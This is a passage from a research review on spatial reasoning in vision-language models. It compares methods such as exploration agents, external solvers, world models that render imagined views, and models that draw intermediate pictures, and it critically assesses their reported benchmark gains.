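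Checking the reasoning steps may help more. Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, trained a model to update its map with each new view and to write short Python statements about it. In the living room, such a statement might be that the lamp's sideways coordinate is greater than the observer's. A program can check each statement, so training can reward correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The model reached 80.5% on MindCube, and on the rotation questions it beat the best earlier method by 29.5 points. Since the reward depends on MindCube's kind of layout, the result does not show how well the method would work in ordinary rooms with many objects.

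### When models rely on their own maps

Li and Yu gave 13 models single photographs of streets and rooms with numbered objects, and had them answer questions and write a scene graph. Adding a correct graph to the prompt along with the photograph raised every model's score, by about 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the model's own graph instead lowered the score of every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash.

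The losses came mainly from questions that require looking up one fact, such as a distance, where the models copied their own earlier mistakes. On questions that combine several facts, most models did better with their own flawed graph than with none. Li and Yu suggest that even an inaccurate graph means a model does not have to keep track of the layout itself. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, and a model that reasons at length might catch more of its own errors. Some distance errors are unavoidable because Li and Yu deliberately withheld the camera data that would help determine the scale.

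*SpatialScout* (2026) measures how accurately agents can map a scene when they choose their own viewpoints. Each object's score is the volume shared by its true bounding box and the agent's, divided by the total volume the two boxes cover. The strongest model averaged 41.7%, and only 3.25% of objects scored above 90%. If an agent correctly estimates the size of a box one metre on each side, a score of 41.7% corresponds to a position error of 41 cm along one axis, and 90% to an error of about 5 cm. An error of 41 cm is often small enough to judge whether one object is left or right of another, but too large to judge whether a sofa fits through a gap.

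### Agents that explore before they answer

In *Theory of Space*, a model has to collect the information itself. It has up to 20 steps to walk to objects it sees, turn, or look around before it answers the questions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues built two versions of the same rooms. Looking around returns a picture in one version and a sentence in the other, for example that a chair is near and to the front left. To separate exploring from reasoning, they also gave each model the observations collected by a simple program. The table shows each model's score as a percentage.

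| Model | Text, program explores | Text, model explores | Pictures, program explores | Pictures, model explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 43.1 | 29.6 |
| People | | 86.7 | | 96.4 |

Three people were tested on five scenes of each kind. They did better with pictures than with text, while all the models did far worse. The rooms and questions are the same in the text and picture columns, so the difference between the columns is the drop in performance caused by formalising from pictures.

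Having to explore hurt performance less, but the models explored badly. In the picture version, the program covered the rooms in about nine steps, whereas the models took 14 or more and gained nothing from the extra steps. GPT-5.2 tended to go through each new door before it had finished looking around the current room.

The researchers also had the models write out a map after every step. When GPT-5.2 worked from pictures, its final maps had 42.0% of positions right but only 20.2% of facing directions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. The maps got worse over time as the models replaced correct entries with wrong ones. When the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects and sent the models back, GPT-5.2 kept the old facing direction for 68.9% of the turned objects in the picture version, compared with 5.5% in the text version.

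A written map may understate what a model knows. Both leading models did slightly worse when they had to write the map before answering than when they answered directly. The maps are still informative, since their accuracy in the picture version correlated with scores on the questions at 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro.

*Thinking on Maps* (2025) found that how an agent explores makes only a modest difference, and that how it records what it finds matters more. This is compatible with *Theory of Space* because all the strategies in *Thinking on Maps* eventually covered enough of the environment, whereas GPT-5.2 often stopped exploring too early.

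*Denser Input, Worse Agent* tests whether a better map is enough to fix these problems. In its pipeline, separate perception agents interpret the pictures, and the map is kept outside the main model. The pipeline reliably improved the map across three frontier models, but the answers improved only for a sufficiently capable model and otherwise stayed the same or got worse. The paper attributes the difference to coverage, the share of objects that end up on the map, which depends on how well the main model explores. An accurate map helps little with questions about a room the agent never entered. Three models are too few to show that a sharp capability threshold exists, let alone to locate it.

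More raw input does not reliably help either, even for a newer model. *SpatialToM* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on recordings of agents exploring a space. Reducing the video from two frames per second to one lowered the model's score for matching objects between the agents' recordings from 10 out of 20 (50%) to 7 out of 20 (35%). The frame rate had no consistent effect on other tasks.

### An external tool for mental rotation

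Mental rotation seems ideal for a tool, because a graphics program can turn an object exactly. Hayashi and Hirata (2026) used 40 mental rotation problems in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*. Each problem shows a stack of small cubes and three alternatives, and the model has to pick the one that is not a rotated copy of the original. GPT-5.2 got 50.0% right without help, while guessing would score 33.3%. People scored 79.2% in an earlier study.

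They then connected GPT-5.2 to a program that stored a three-dimensional model of every stack. GPT-5.2 could send commands such as "left:30", and the program turned the object by that angle and returned a picture. GPT-5.2 scored between 50.0% and 62.5% over ten runs. GPT-5.4, a later model, scored between 45% and 52% over three runs. Showing a full turn of each object as a long series of pictures gave 52.5% in a single run.

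In another version, GPT-5.2 could reset any object to a standard position, and its score rose to between 85% and 97.5%. The program had stored matching objects in the same orientation, so resetting them made them look identical. The tool had in effect solved the problem, since GPT-5.2 only had to spot the picture that differed.

The models had difficulty steering the tool. Hayashi and Hirata showed GPT-5.2 pairs of pictures in which an object had turned by 15 degrees, and it named the direction correctly in one of six cases. In another test, a model had up to 12 attempts to rotate an object to match a target picture, and succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. The reconstruction network VGGT found the right rotation in 41 of the 80 cases from the two pictures alone.

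Hayashi and Hirata conclude that frontier models lack basic abilities, such as seeing two pictures as one object in motion. Their evidence for GPT-5.2 is strong, but each score comes from only 40 problems and has a standard error of about eight points. They did not test GPT-6, which did well on MMSI-Bench's questions about camera movement, so newer models may steer such a tool much better.

The design also provides little evidence about exact tools in general, because the program returned pictures that GPT-5.2 then had to interpret. If a model could correctly list the coordinates of the small cubes, a short program could try all 24 rotations of a cube and determine without error whether one stack can be turned to match another.

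### Leaving only perception to the model

In *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability*, Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of a planning problem a VLM should formalise itself. The task is to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, using photographs taken from the front and the side. In the hardest small scenes, one block hides another, so a single photograph does not show which of the two supports the block above.

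They compared three ways of dividing the work:

- The VLM does everything and writes the moves.
- The VLM combines the two views into a formal description of each arrangement, and a planning program finds the moves.
- The VLM only lists the stacks it sees in each photograph, and programs do the rest.

In the last version, a constraint solver combines the lists. Each reported contact between two blocks is weighted evidence, and the only strict rule is that two blocks can't occupy the same place. If the views conflict, the solver gives extra weight to contacts involving a block whose neighbours are not in dispute. It then returns the arrangement that agrees with the contacts with the greatest total weight. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, out of 110 in each row.

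| Scenes | Gemma-4-31B: everything | Gemma-4-31B: formal description | Gemma-4-31B: lists only | Gemini 3.1 Pro: everything | Gemini 3.1 Pro: formal description | Gemini 3.1 Pro: lists only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden supports | 1 | 0 | 97 | 73 | 71 | 100 |
| 6 blocks | 82 | 62 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 blocks | 2 | 2 | 22 | 29 | 93 | 100 |
| 100 blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 84 |

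When supports were hidden, using the formal description worked no better than leaving the whole task to the VLM. The planning program worked correctly but could not make up for the error in the description. The two views disagreed about 31% of the block placements. When the open-weight models, Gemma and a Qwen model, had to combine the views themselves, they chose the right version 50% to 61% of the time, while the solver did so at least 99.8% of the time.

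The solver works so well partly because Nguyen and colleagues built the rules of the blocks world into it, for example that every block stands directly on one other block or on the table. Even when the prompt stated these rules, no open-weight model solved more than 3% of the hidden-support problems without the solver. The models also received a complete list of the blocks in advance, which would not be available in a real room. A solver for furniture would need a much richer set of rules, and Nguyen and colleagues do not estimate how hard those would be to write.

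In scenes with 100 blocks, 92.3% of the relations that Gemma reported were right, but it reported only 9.7% of those present, and no solver can restore blocks that the model left out. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 98.9% of them. Image resolution may explain part of Gemma's failure, because more blocks in a photograph leave fewer pixels for each block and its printed number. A weaker model, Gemma-4-12B, solved only 13% of the hidden-support problems even with the solver, so its lists from single photographs must already have been wrong.

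## Experiments that add a world model to a vision-language model

The programs in the previous section worked only with what someone had already seen and recorded. A world model can generate an image of the scene from a place where no camera has been. Researchers have combined world models with VLMs in three ways. The world model can render extra views while the VLM is answering, pass its internal vectors to the VLM in place of images, or generate training material for the VLM beforehand. Other studies train a single network to generate its own images as it reasons. Robots also use world models to plan actions, but the experiments in this section all test question answering.

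A view that a world model generates from a photograph can help a VLM, even though it holds no more information about that particular room than the photograph does. A question about left and right becomes easy once an image shows the scene from a suitable viewpoint, and the world model may have learned things about typical rooms that the VLM hasn't. That knowledge can also mislead, because a world model that has to draw the floor behind a sofa will draw a plausible floor, whatever is really there.

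### Searching through imagined views

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindJourney*, connected unmodified VLMs to a video-generating model that takes one photograph and a camera path and renders what the camera would see along it. The search works as follows:

1. Starting from the photograph, the world model renders the view after each permitted camera move. The moves are a step forward, a turn to the left and a turn to the right, each repeated up to k times. With k = 3, steps of 0.25 m and turns of 10 degrees, this gives nine views.
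2. The VLM receives the question, the views and a sentence describing each move. It scores every view twice, for how useful it is for answering now and for how useful it would be to keep exploring from there.
3. The software discards low-scoring views, saves the most useful ones, and starts the next round from the most promising positions.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the VLM answers from the original photograph and the saved views.

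The main test was SAT-Real, a set of 150 multiple-choice questions about real photographs. The questions cover how the camera moved between two pictures, whether an object moved, which way to turn to face a goal, what an action would change, and how a scene looks from another position. With a world model that Yang and colleagues trained, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 68.0% for GPT-4o, from 67.3% to 82.6% for GPT-4.1, and from 74.6% to 84.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With Stable Virtual Camera, an existing model that renders a scene from chosen camera positions, o1 reached only 77.3%.

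Each of these scores has a standard error of about four points. If the scores are treated as independent samples, GPT-4.1's gain is about three standard errors and GPT-4o's gain of 7.7 points is about one and a half. The effect also varied by question type. With Stable Virtual Camera, o1 rose from 78.3% to 100% on camera movement but fell from 82.6% to 65.2% on object movement (from 19 to 15 correct answers out of 23). The world model moves the camera through a static scene, so its views contain no evidence about whether an object moved, and they may distract the VLM from the two real photographs, which do.

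Jha, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling*, tested whether the VLM's scoring of views improves accuracy. They ran the search with InternVL3-14B, an open-weight VLM, and Stable Virtual Camera, and compared MindJourney's scoring with choosing views at random. Averaged over four settings (one to four saved views), accuracy after one round of search was 65.0% with the scoring and 64.2% with random choice. After two rounds, it was 66.8% and 61.7%. The scoring therefore added little after one round and perhaps five points after two. It was also biased toward left turns, which made up about half of the moves it selected.

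Jha and colleagues then replaced the single usefulness score with one based on small claims that a VLM writes about each view, such as that one object has moved behind another. A second pass judges whether the view supports each claim, and the view's score is the share of supported claims multiplied by the average confidence. This method averaged 69.0% after one round and 68.0% after two. On the harder MMSI-Bench, no method of choosing views gave consistent gains, and results stayed between about 27% and 36%.

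They suggest that the generated views are the bottleneck on MMSI-Bench, and report that these scored lower on quality than the views for SAT (4.53 against 5.12). This score predicts how attractive people would find a picture. It is weak evidence about geometry, because an attractive picture can still show a chair on the wrong side of a table.

Without imagined views, InternVL3-14B scored 41.3% in these tests, so even random views seemed to add more than 20 points. Yang and colleagues had measured 59.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. This gap between the baselines is larger than almost any gain in this literature, and it presumably comes from the prompt or the settings. A better control would give the VLM extra copies of the original photograph, to show how much of the gain comes from the longer prompt. Real photographs taken from the imagined positions would show how much the rendering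 errors lower accuracy.

### Deciding whether to imagine

*When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of running such a search on every question. On SAT-Real, the VLM scored 62.0% without imagination and 66.6% with it, at about 30 times the inference time. It would have scored 75.3% if it had used imagination only where that led to a right answer. The paper classed imagination as unnecessary in 54% of cases, because the model was right without it, and as helpful in 14%. In the remaining cases, the model answered wrongly after imagining, which could have been due to a badly drawn view, an uninformative view, or a good view that the VLM failed to use.

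On 150 questions, the three scores correspond to 93, 100 and 113 right answers, so imagination corrected 20 answers and made 13 right ones wrong. If imagination had no real effect, a split at least this uneven among 33 changed answers would still occur about three times in ten, so the 4.6-point gain is weak evidence by itself. The 75.3% score is more interesting, but reaching it requires knowing beforehand which of the two answers is right, and some of the 20 corrections may have been lucky guesses.

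AVIC gives a VLM the photograph and the question five times. Each time, the VLM either decides to skip imagining new views or writes a plan of up to six small moves (turns of 9 degrees and steps of 0.25 m). If the majority favors imagining, Stable Virtual Camera renders the plans, another prompt scores each complete sequence of views from 0 to 9, and the answering model receives only the best sequence. In a second version, AVIC-R, a small model trained with reinforcement learning makes the decision and writes the plans. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SAT-Real, with Stable Virtual Camera as the world model throughout.

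| Answering model | No imagination | MindJourney | AVIC | AVIC-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 59.3 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| o1 | 74.6 | 77.3 | 85.3 | 80.0 |

AVIC matched or beat the full search in every row of the table while calling the world model about once per question instead of 12 times. With GPT-4.1, an average question took 3.9 seconds without imagination, 178 seconds with MindJourney and 29 seconds with AVIC. The differences in accuracy between MindJourney and AVIC are mostly small, and Yu and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences on 150 questions. The baseline for GPT-4.1 is also unstable. Without help, the model scored 74.0% here but 67.3% in the MindJourney paper, which accounts for much of the difference between a gain of 3.3 points and one of 15.3.

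Deciding when to imagine was less useful than planning what to imagine. When GPT-4.1 decided when to imagine but the software kept the old search, accuracy was 73.3%, slightly below the score with no imagination. VLMs are also bad at recognizing when they need the world model. Given the choice, GPT-4o called the world model on every question about camera movement, where the call improved the answer 5.6% of the time, and on no question about object movement. Overall, it called the world model in 44% of the cases that needed it.

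AVIC-R learns whether to call the world model from a reward of 1 for a right answer, with penalties of 0.1 for each camera move and 0.5 for skipping imagination and then answering wrongly, plus a penalty for unreadable output. Without the penalty for wrong skips, the small model learned to skip too often, and accuracy with GPT-4o as the answering model fell from 77.3% to 62.7%. With it, the trained model calls the world model on 92% of questions, which is surprising given the finding that imagination was unnecessary in 54% of cases. AVIC-R saves computation by keeping its plans short rather than by rarely using imagination.

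Short plans are consistent with another result, in which one imagined view raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 74% to 76% and two raised it to 80%, but further views added nothing and eventually lowered it. Imagined views helped most on questions that describe an action, such as what would be visible after turning left. They fixed 57.1% of the errors on these questions and 28.5% of those on questions about how the camera or an object had moved. The percentages are consistent with 12 of 21 errors and 2 of 7, and with counts that small the difference is suggestive at best.

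The quality of the world model matters as much as the gate. When Yu and colleagues replaced Stable Virtual Camera with Cosmos, which has less stable camera paths and noisier geometry, the score of o1 with AVIC fell from 85.3% to 77.3%. AVIC's gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On MMSI-Bench, it raised GPT-4o from 30.3% to 32.3% and GPT-4.1 from 30.9% to 33.8%, and on a small version of MindCube it raised GPT-4o from 36.5% to 38.7%.

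Yu and colleagues also calculated what AVIC-R would score if someone who knew the answers made its decisions. Its score would rise from 77.3% to 88.0% with perfect choices of when to imagine, and to 95.3% with perfect choices among the sampled camera paths as well. These figures overstate the room for improvement, because several different attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option by luck, and a judge who knows the answer will always pick that attempt.

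### Reading the world model's vectors

World models like Stable Virtual Camera generate a picture by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Along the way, every layer of the network produces vectors that encode depth, shape and position to varying degrees. In MindJourney and AVIC, the world model turns these vectors into pixels, and the VLM's vision encoder turns the pixels back into vectors. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorldMind* that this conversion loses spatial detail, so they pass the world model's vectors directly to the VLM.

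Not all of the vectors are equally useful. Wang and colleagues took candidates from four layers and four denoising steps, 16 combinations in all, and kept the eight that contributed most to answering questions. They then trained in three stages:

1. A small adapter network learned to convert the vectors into the format that the language model reads. During some of this training they withheld the ordinary picture vectors, as GeoSR does, so that the VLM could not ignore the new ones.
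2. The VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, learned from 10,000 worked examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In these, reasoning in words alternates with camera moves, and after each move the world model returns vectors for the new view.
3. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions rewarded useful intermediate moves as well as right answers.

The reward for a single move is

r = c_action × c_state × ΔV,

where ΔV is the change in the estimated probability of reaching the right answer, c_action measures whether the move matches what the model wrote that it intended, and c_state measures how closely the generated vectors resemble those of the true view. The true view is available because this part of the training uses simulated rooms. If a move raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.7, matches the intention (c_action = 1) and has c_state = 0.5, it earns 0.15. A move that raises the model's confidence through an invented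 view earns little, which is the purpose of multiplying the terms instead of adding them. On VSI-Bench, this reward brought accuracy to 70.2, compared with 68.1 when only the final answer counted.

The table gives WorldMind's scores on three benchmarks. The rows from longer reasoning to vectors come from a smaller experiment than the last row.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube (small version) |
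|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 57.4 | 29.4 | 40.9 |
| Longer reasoning in words | 55.9 | 29.7 | 40.7 |
| World model returns pictures | 63.4 | 33.6 | 48.4 |
| World model returns vectors | 65.2 | 36.2 | 48.5 |
| Full WorldMind | 71.1 | 43.4 | 59.2 |

The average of the three scores is 42.6 for the model alone, 48.5 with pictures and 50.0 with vectors. Most of the improvement in the small experiment therefore comes from having a world model at all. Vectors scored only 1.5 points higher than pictures on average, with almost no difference on MindCube. Wang and colleagues found something similar in a preliminary study, where they fine-tuned the VLM on pictures or vectors of the same observed scenes. Pictures did better with little training data, and vectors did better with more.

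The full system gains about 15 points on average, but the experiment does not show how much of this comes from the world model. The training data include VSI-590K, whose questions closely resemble those in VSI-Bench. Cambrian-S, which trained on the same set and uses no world model, scores 67.5 on VSI-Bench in the same comparison. Measuring the world model's contribution would require training Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions and worked examples without the simulated views. Familiar questions are a weaker explanation for the result on MMSI-Bench, where Cambrian-S scores only 25.9.

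### Generated views as training data

Using a world model only to prepare training data avoids the heavy computation of running it for every question. In *World2VLM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from frames of scanned and simulated rooms. For each frame they chose a camera movement, had a world model render the resulting view, and ran an object detector on the pictures. They then turned each pair of views into inverse and forward questions. Suppose a television is near the right edge of the first picture and in the centre of the second. An inverse question asks which camera movement explains the change. A forward question gives the first picture and the movement, and might ask whether the television will still be visible or where it will appear.

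They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 such examples and then applied reinforcement learning with about 1,000 more. They repeated the procedure with a different world model, HY-WorldPlay, which generates video in response to actions. For comparison, they tested the VLM without this training, using a MindJourney-style search. Scores are out of 100.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SAT-Real | SAT-Synthesized | VSI-Bench | MindCube |
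|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Untrained, with MindJourney-style search | 31.3 | 51.8 | 37.7 | 33.9 |
| World2VLM, taught by Stable Virtual Camera | 72.7 | 59.2 | 41.6 | 34.9 |
| World2VLM, taught by HY-WorldPlay | 69.3 | 65.2 | 39.1 | 36.9 |

The average over the four tests rose from 36.6 to about 52 with either world model. More than three-quarters of that gain came from the two SAT tests, whose questions about camera moves and their consequences are much like the training questions. The training carried over only partly to VSI-Bench and MindCube, where scores rose by 5.6 to 8.6 points, and a MindCube score of 36.9 is not far above the 32 or so expected from guessing.

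Training on both kinds of question worked better than training on one. After the supervised stage, the four-test average was 46.8 with both, 43.4 with forward questions only and 41.5 with inverse questions only. All these versions used generated views, so they do not show that a world model was needed. True pairs of views could be used instead, because the scanned rooms come from ScanNet videos with recorded camera positions, and the simulated rooms can be rendered exactly from any position. Training on true pairs would show whether the generated views are as good or whether their errors lower the scores. Errors matter particularly for forward questions, because if the world model leaves out the television, the label will wrongly indicate that it has gone out of view.

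The search at answer time lowered this VLM's SAT-Real score by 13.3 points, although a similar search had helped InternVL3-14B and GPT-4o. Accuracy on questions about turning towards a goal fell from 50.0% to 16.7%. The method relies on the VLM to score views and then interpret several of them, and a weak 7-billion-parameter model may do both badly. The comparison comes from a group with a competing method, but Yu and colleagues also found that an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed poorly as the gatekeeper in AVIC.

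### Models that draw as they reason

A unified model such as BAGEL can draw an intermediate state and then reason about it. Wu and colleagues tested when this helps, using their seven-task suite, VisWorld-Eval. The table gives the percentage scores of two general models without extra training, and what happened when Wu and colleagues trained BAGEL to include pictures in its reasoning.

| Task | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Effect of pictures in BAGEL's reasoning |
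|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Count the holes after a folded, punched sheet is opened | 25.6 | 6.4 | Large gain |
| Multi-hop manipulation | Track coloured objects through a list of changes | 75.4 | 73.9 | Large gain |
| Ball tracking | Find which hole a bouncing ball enters first | 55.3 | 34.8 | Large gain |
| Cube projection | Count coloured cubes from an unseen side of a stack | 52.7 | 44.5 | Large gain |
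| Real scenes | Relate the camera to objects and regions (from MMSI-Bench) | 41.3 | 44.8 | Gain |
| Maze | List the path through a five-by-five maze | 73.9 | 0.6 | No clear gain |
| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target | 99.3 | 62.8 | No clear gain |

The comparison is more controlled than most because Wu and colleagues kept the base model and questions the same for each task. They prepared worked solutions in up to three forms, with the intermediate states omitted, written as text or drawn, and trained a separate copy of BAGEL on each. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is built on the same language model, on the text forms for three tasks. It did about as well as BAGEL trained on text and worse than BAGEL trained on pictures, so the results don't come from BAGEL being unusually bad at reasoning in words. Reinforcement learning improved all the versions but didn't close the gap between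 text and pictures.

On paper folding, the version with pictures needed less than a quarter of the training examples to match the version with text. On cube projection, the researchers compared the intermediate views with the true ones, ignoring colour. The drawn views had the right shape more than half of the time, while the views written as symbols almost never did for larger stacks. However, about half of the questions needed only a mirror image of a view already given.

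The text versions are not the strongest possible alternative. Ball tracking and multi-hop manipulation had no version with written states, because Wu and colleagues judged that models cannot locate objects and do the arithmetic precisely enough without tools. Once it had read the starting position, a model with access to Python could compute a bouncing ball's path or unfold a sheet exactly, but the experiments did not test this.

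### The trade-off between information and accuracy

Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's answers can be from ideal ones. Suppose the ideal reasoning for a question Q with pictures I consists of H steps, each with a thought r and a resulting observation o, followed by the answer A. Let KL(p ‖ p_θ) measure how far the model's probabilities p_θ are from the ideal ones p, with zero meaning that they are identical. Their first theorem is

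KL(p(A | Q, I) ‖ p_θ(A | Q, I)) ≤ (sum of H + 1 reasoning errors) + (sum of H world-modelling errors).

A reasoning error is the divergence in choosing the next thought or the answer, given everything so far. A world-modelling error is the divergence in predicting the next observation. A model that writes or draws no intermediate states has no world-modelling errors, but choosing each thought may be harder.

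Invented numbers for a three-step task illustrate the trade-off. The bound has four reasoning terms and three world-modelling terms. If a model reasons without intermediate pictures and each reasoning error is 0.3, the bound is 1.2. If pictures reduce each reasoning error to 0.1 but each picture adds an error of 0.2, the bound is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, which is better. If each picture instead adds an error of 0.3, the bound is 1.3, and the model would do better without pictures.

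A second theorem limits how much the observations can reduce uncertainty about the next thought. The reduction is at most the information they carry about the true states, and at most the information about those states that the thought requires. Rendering a maze's brickwork in detail therefore adds to the world-modelling error without making the next turn easier to choose. As a corollary, intermediate observations don't reduce uncertainty at all if the first picture fully determines the starting state and each action has only one possible result.

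Wu and colleagues attribute the results on mazes and Sokoban to the simplicity of the states, which consist of only one or two positions, and note that the corollary fits the maze result. But ball tracking also satisfies the corollary's conditions, since the starting picture shows the ball's position and direction and the walls reflect it perfectly. Paper folding is deterministic too, and pictures helped greatly on both tasks. The corollary assumes unlimited data and capacity. Under that assumption, a model could also solve mazes of any size without written steps, which the theory of connectivity suggests real transformers can't do. So intermediate pictures probably help in the way written steps do, by spreading a computation over many passes, and they help more where the model has seen the process in videos and images. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about training data, noting that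 the internet has many demonstrations of paper folding but few detailed verbal descriptions of it.

Their experiment on hidden states better explains the maze result. They trained BAGEL on maze solutions with every coordinate masked, and then trained small networks to read the masked coordinates from its activations. The networks recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, so the model was tracking its position without writing it down. That is easy in a maze five cells wide, and the finding may not extend to mazes 24 cells wide, where GPT-6 Astra often fails. Ge and colleagues also tried generated images on MindTopo, where an inaccurate drawing can change the topology.

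Bounds of this kind are upper limits on error, and a smaller limit doesn't guarantee more right answers, so they cannot prove that pictures are the better medium for any particular task. They do give a reason to expect both successes and failures, depending on whether the model draws accurately enough.

### Learning when to draw

In *SpatialImaginer*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to choose between words and pictures. They ran three VLMs on every training question and selected it for a picture if at least two of the three attempts failed. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote instructions for an image generator, which drew a map of the room from above or a view from another position. For questions about distance, they used measured depth maps because image generators handle metric depth badly. They discarded pictures with obvious errors and kept the others only if a smaller VLM could answer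 the question from the picture alone. Just under half of the pictures passed, and the final set has about 15,000 solutions with pictures and 16,000 with words only.

The finished model scored 63.7 on VSI-Bench, compared with 31.4 for the original BAGEL. Most of the improvement came before the model learned to generate pictures, when a preliminary stage of training on 281,000 ordinary spatial questions raised the score to 59.1. Training on the new solutions with picture generation switched off brought it to 61.8, and switching generation on added the last 1.9 points. Generation added 3.9 points on SPAR-Bench and 5.2 on 3DSRBench.

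The pictures in the training data were also easier to use than those the model draws itself. Gemini 3 Pro had the right answer when it wrote the drawing instructions, although they forbade writing the answer in the picture, and the filter kept only pictures from which another model could get the answer. At test time, SpatialImaginer has to work out the layout before drawing it, so if it gets the sofa's position wrong, it will draw a clear picture with the sofa in the wrong place.

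Li and colleagues also report that reasoning in words can lower scores. They trained BAGEL on the same questions with and without written reasoning. The version trained with it scored lower on VSI-Bench's numerical questions (51.7 against 58.3) but slightly higher on the multiple-choice ones (47.0 against 45.1). In WorldMind, longer written reasoning lowered the VSI-Bench score by 1.5 points. These models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the drop may not occur in large models trained to reason at length.

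### Comparison with frontier models

The strongest answering model that these trials paired with a separate world model is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. The others are GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On MMSI-Bench, AVIC brought GPT-4.1 to 33.8% and WorldMind brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 43.4%, while Gong and colleagues list 71.0% for GPT-6. On VSI-Bench, SpatialImaginer scored 63.7, compared with the 55.0 that Li and colleagues measured for GPT-5, the 52.5 they measured for Gemini 3 Pro and the 79.2 they list for people. *ReVSI* reports 60.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which narrows SpatialImaginer's lead over that model to about three points.

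It is unclear whether a stronger VLM would gain as much. In the SAT-Real table, the always-on search raised the scores of the two weakest models by 7.4 and 9.0 points, and those of the two strongest by only 3.3 and 2.7. AVIC's gains show no such decline and were largest with o1. Four models and 150 questions are too few to tell. On MMSI-Bench, GPT-6's best scores are already on questions about how the camera moved, where imagined views helped o1 most. Its worst are on questions relating the camera's position to an object's, one of the two kinds of real-scene question on which Wu and colleagues found a benefit from drawing.

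FlowBench comes closest to testing a world model with current vision-language models. For comparison, Liu and colleagues showed the models a photograph of the actual result, which is what a perfect world model would supply. On robot workspaces, the photograph raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by no more than five points. An imperfect world model would probably add less on such questions. However, the workspaces are simple scenes, and a single picture shows everything relevant. Imagined views help most when the answer depends on a viewpoint the camera never had.

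## Tests of whether world models keep geometry and topology right

A predicted picture can improve an answer only if it is right about what the question asks. In AVIC, switching to a world model with noisier geometry lowered o1's score by eight points. But a VLM's answers measure the world model only indirectly, so several groups have tested the predictions themselves. Some check whether the frames of a generated video follow the rules of a puzzle. Others move the camera away from a place and back, and measure whether the place is still the same.

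### Planners that draw the next state

Ge and colleagues tried generated pictures and videos as an aid on six MindTopo tasks. Three VLMs acted as planners, choosing the answer or the next move. At any step, up to ten times per puzzle, a planner could describe what should happen next, and OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-2 edited the current picture to show it. The planner then used both pictures to decide. The edited picture was meant to show escape routes in fence puzzles and, in knot puzzles, a strand moving without changing which strand is on top at a crossing.

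The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved without and with drawings. Some of these puzzles use easier settings than the main benchmark, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Task | GPT-5.6-Luna, without | GPT-5.6-Luna, with | GPT-5.4-mini, without | GPT-5.4-mini, with | InternVL3.5-241B, without | InternVL3.5-241B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knots | 26.0 | 57.1 | 25.7 | 60.0 | 42.9 | 56.2 |
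| Sheep (enclosure) | 30.3 | 68.6 | 19.0 | 57.1 | 17.1 | 30.5 |
| 2D Maze | 22.2 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Untangle | 19.0 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| One Stroke | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pipe | 29.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Out of 105 puzzles per task, GPT-5.4-mini solved 36 more on Knots and 40 more on Sheep with drawings than without, gains far larger than chance would produce. On Untangle, it solved 25 puzzles without drawings and only 7 with them. The results probably differ because of how the planner uses the drawings. Each Knots or Sheep puzzle has one question about a scene, so a roughly correct drawing can still lead to the right answer. In Untangle, a drawing that puts a rope end in the wrong hole can lead to a wrong move, and the planner has to continue from there.

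The gains don't establish that GPT-Image-2 predicts ropes and fences correctly, because they may come from its interpreting the original picture better than the planner does. Showing the planner a true next state from MindTopo's own simulator would help to separate the two effects. The 57% score on Sheep may also require little understanding of fences, since in a separate control Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 56% on Sheep from the text alone and 61% with the picture.

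GPT-5.6-Luna's large gains in the first three rows are also uncertain, because its scores with and without drawings on those tasks come from different sets of questions. Drawings did not improve the other two planners' scores on mazes. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found no clear gain when BAGEL used drawings to work through small mazes.

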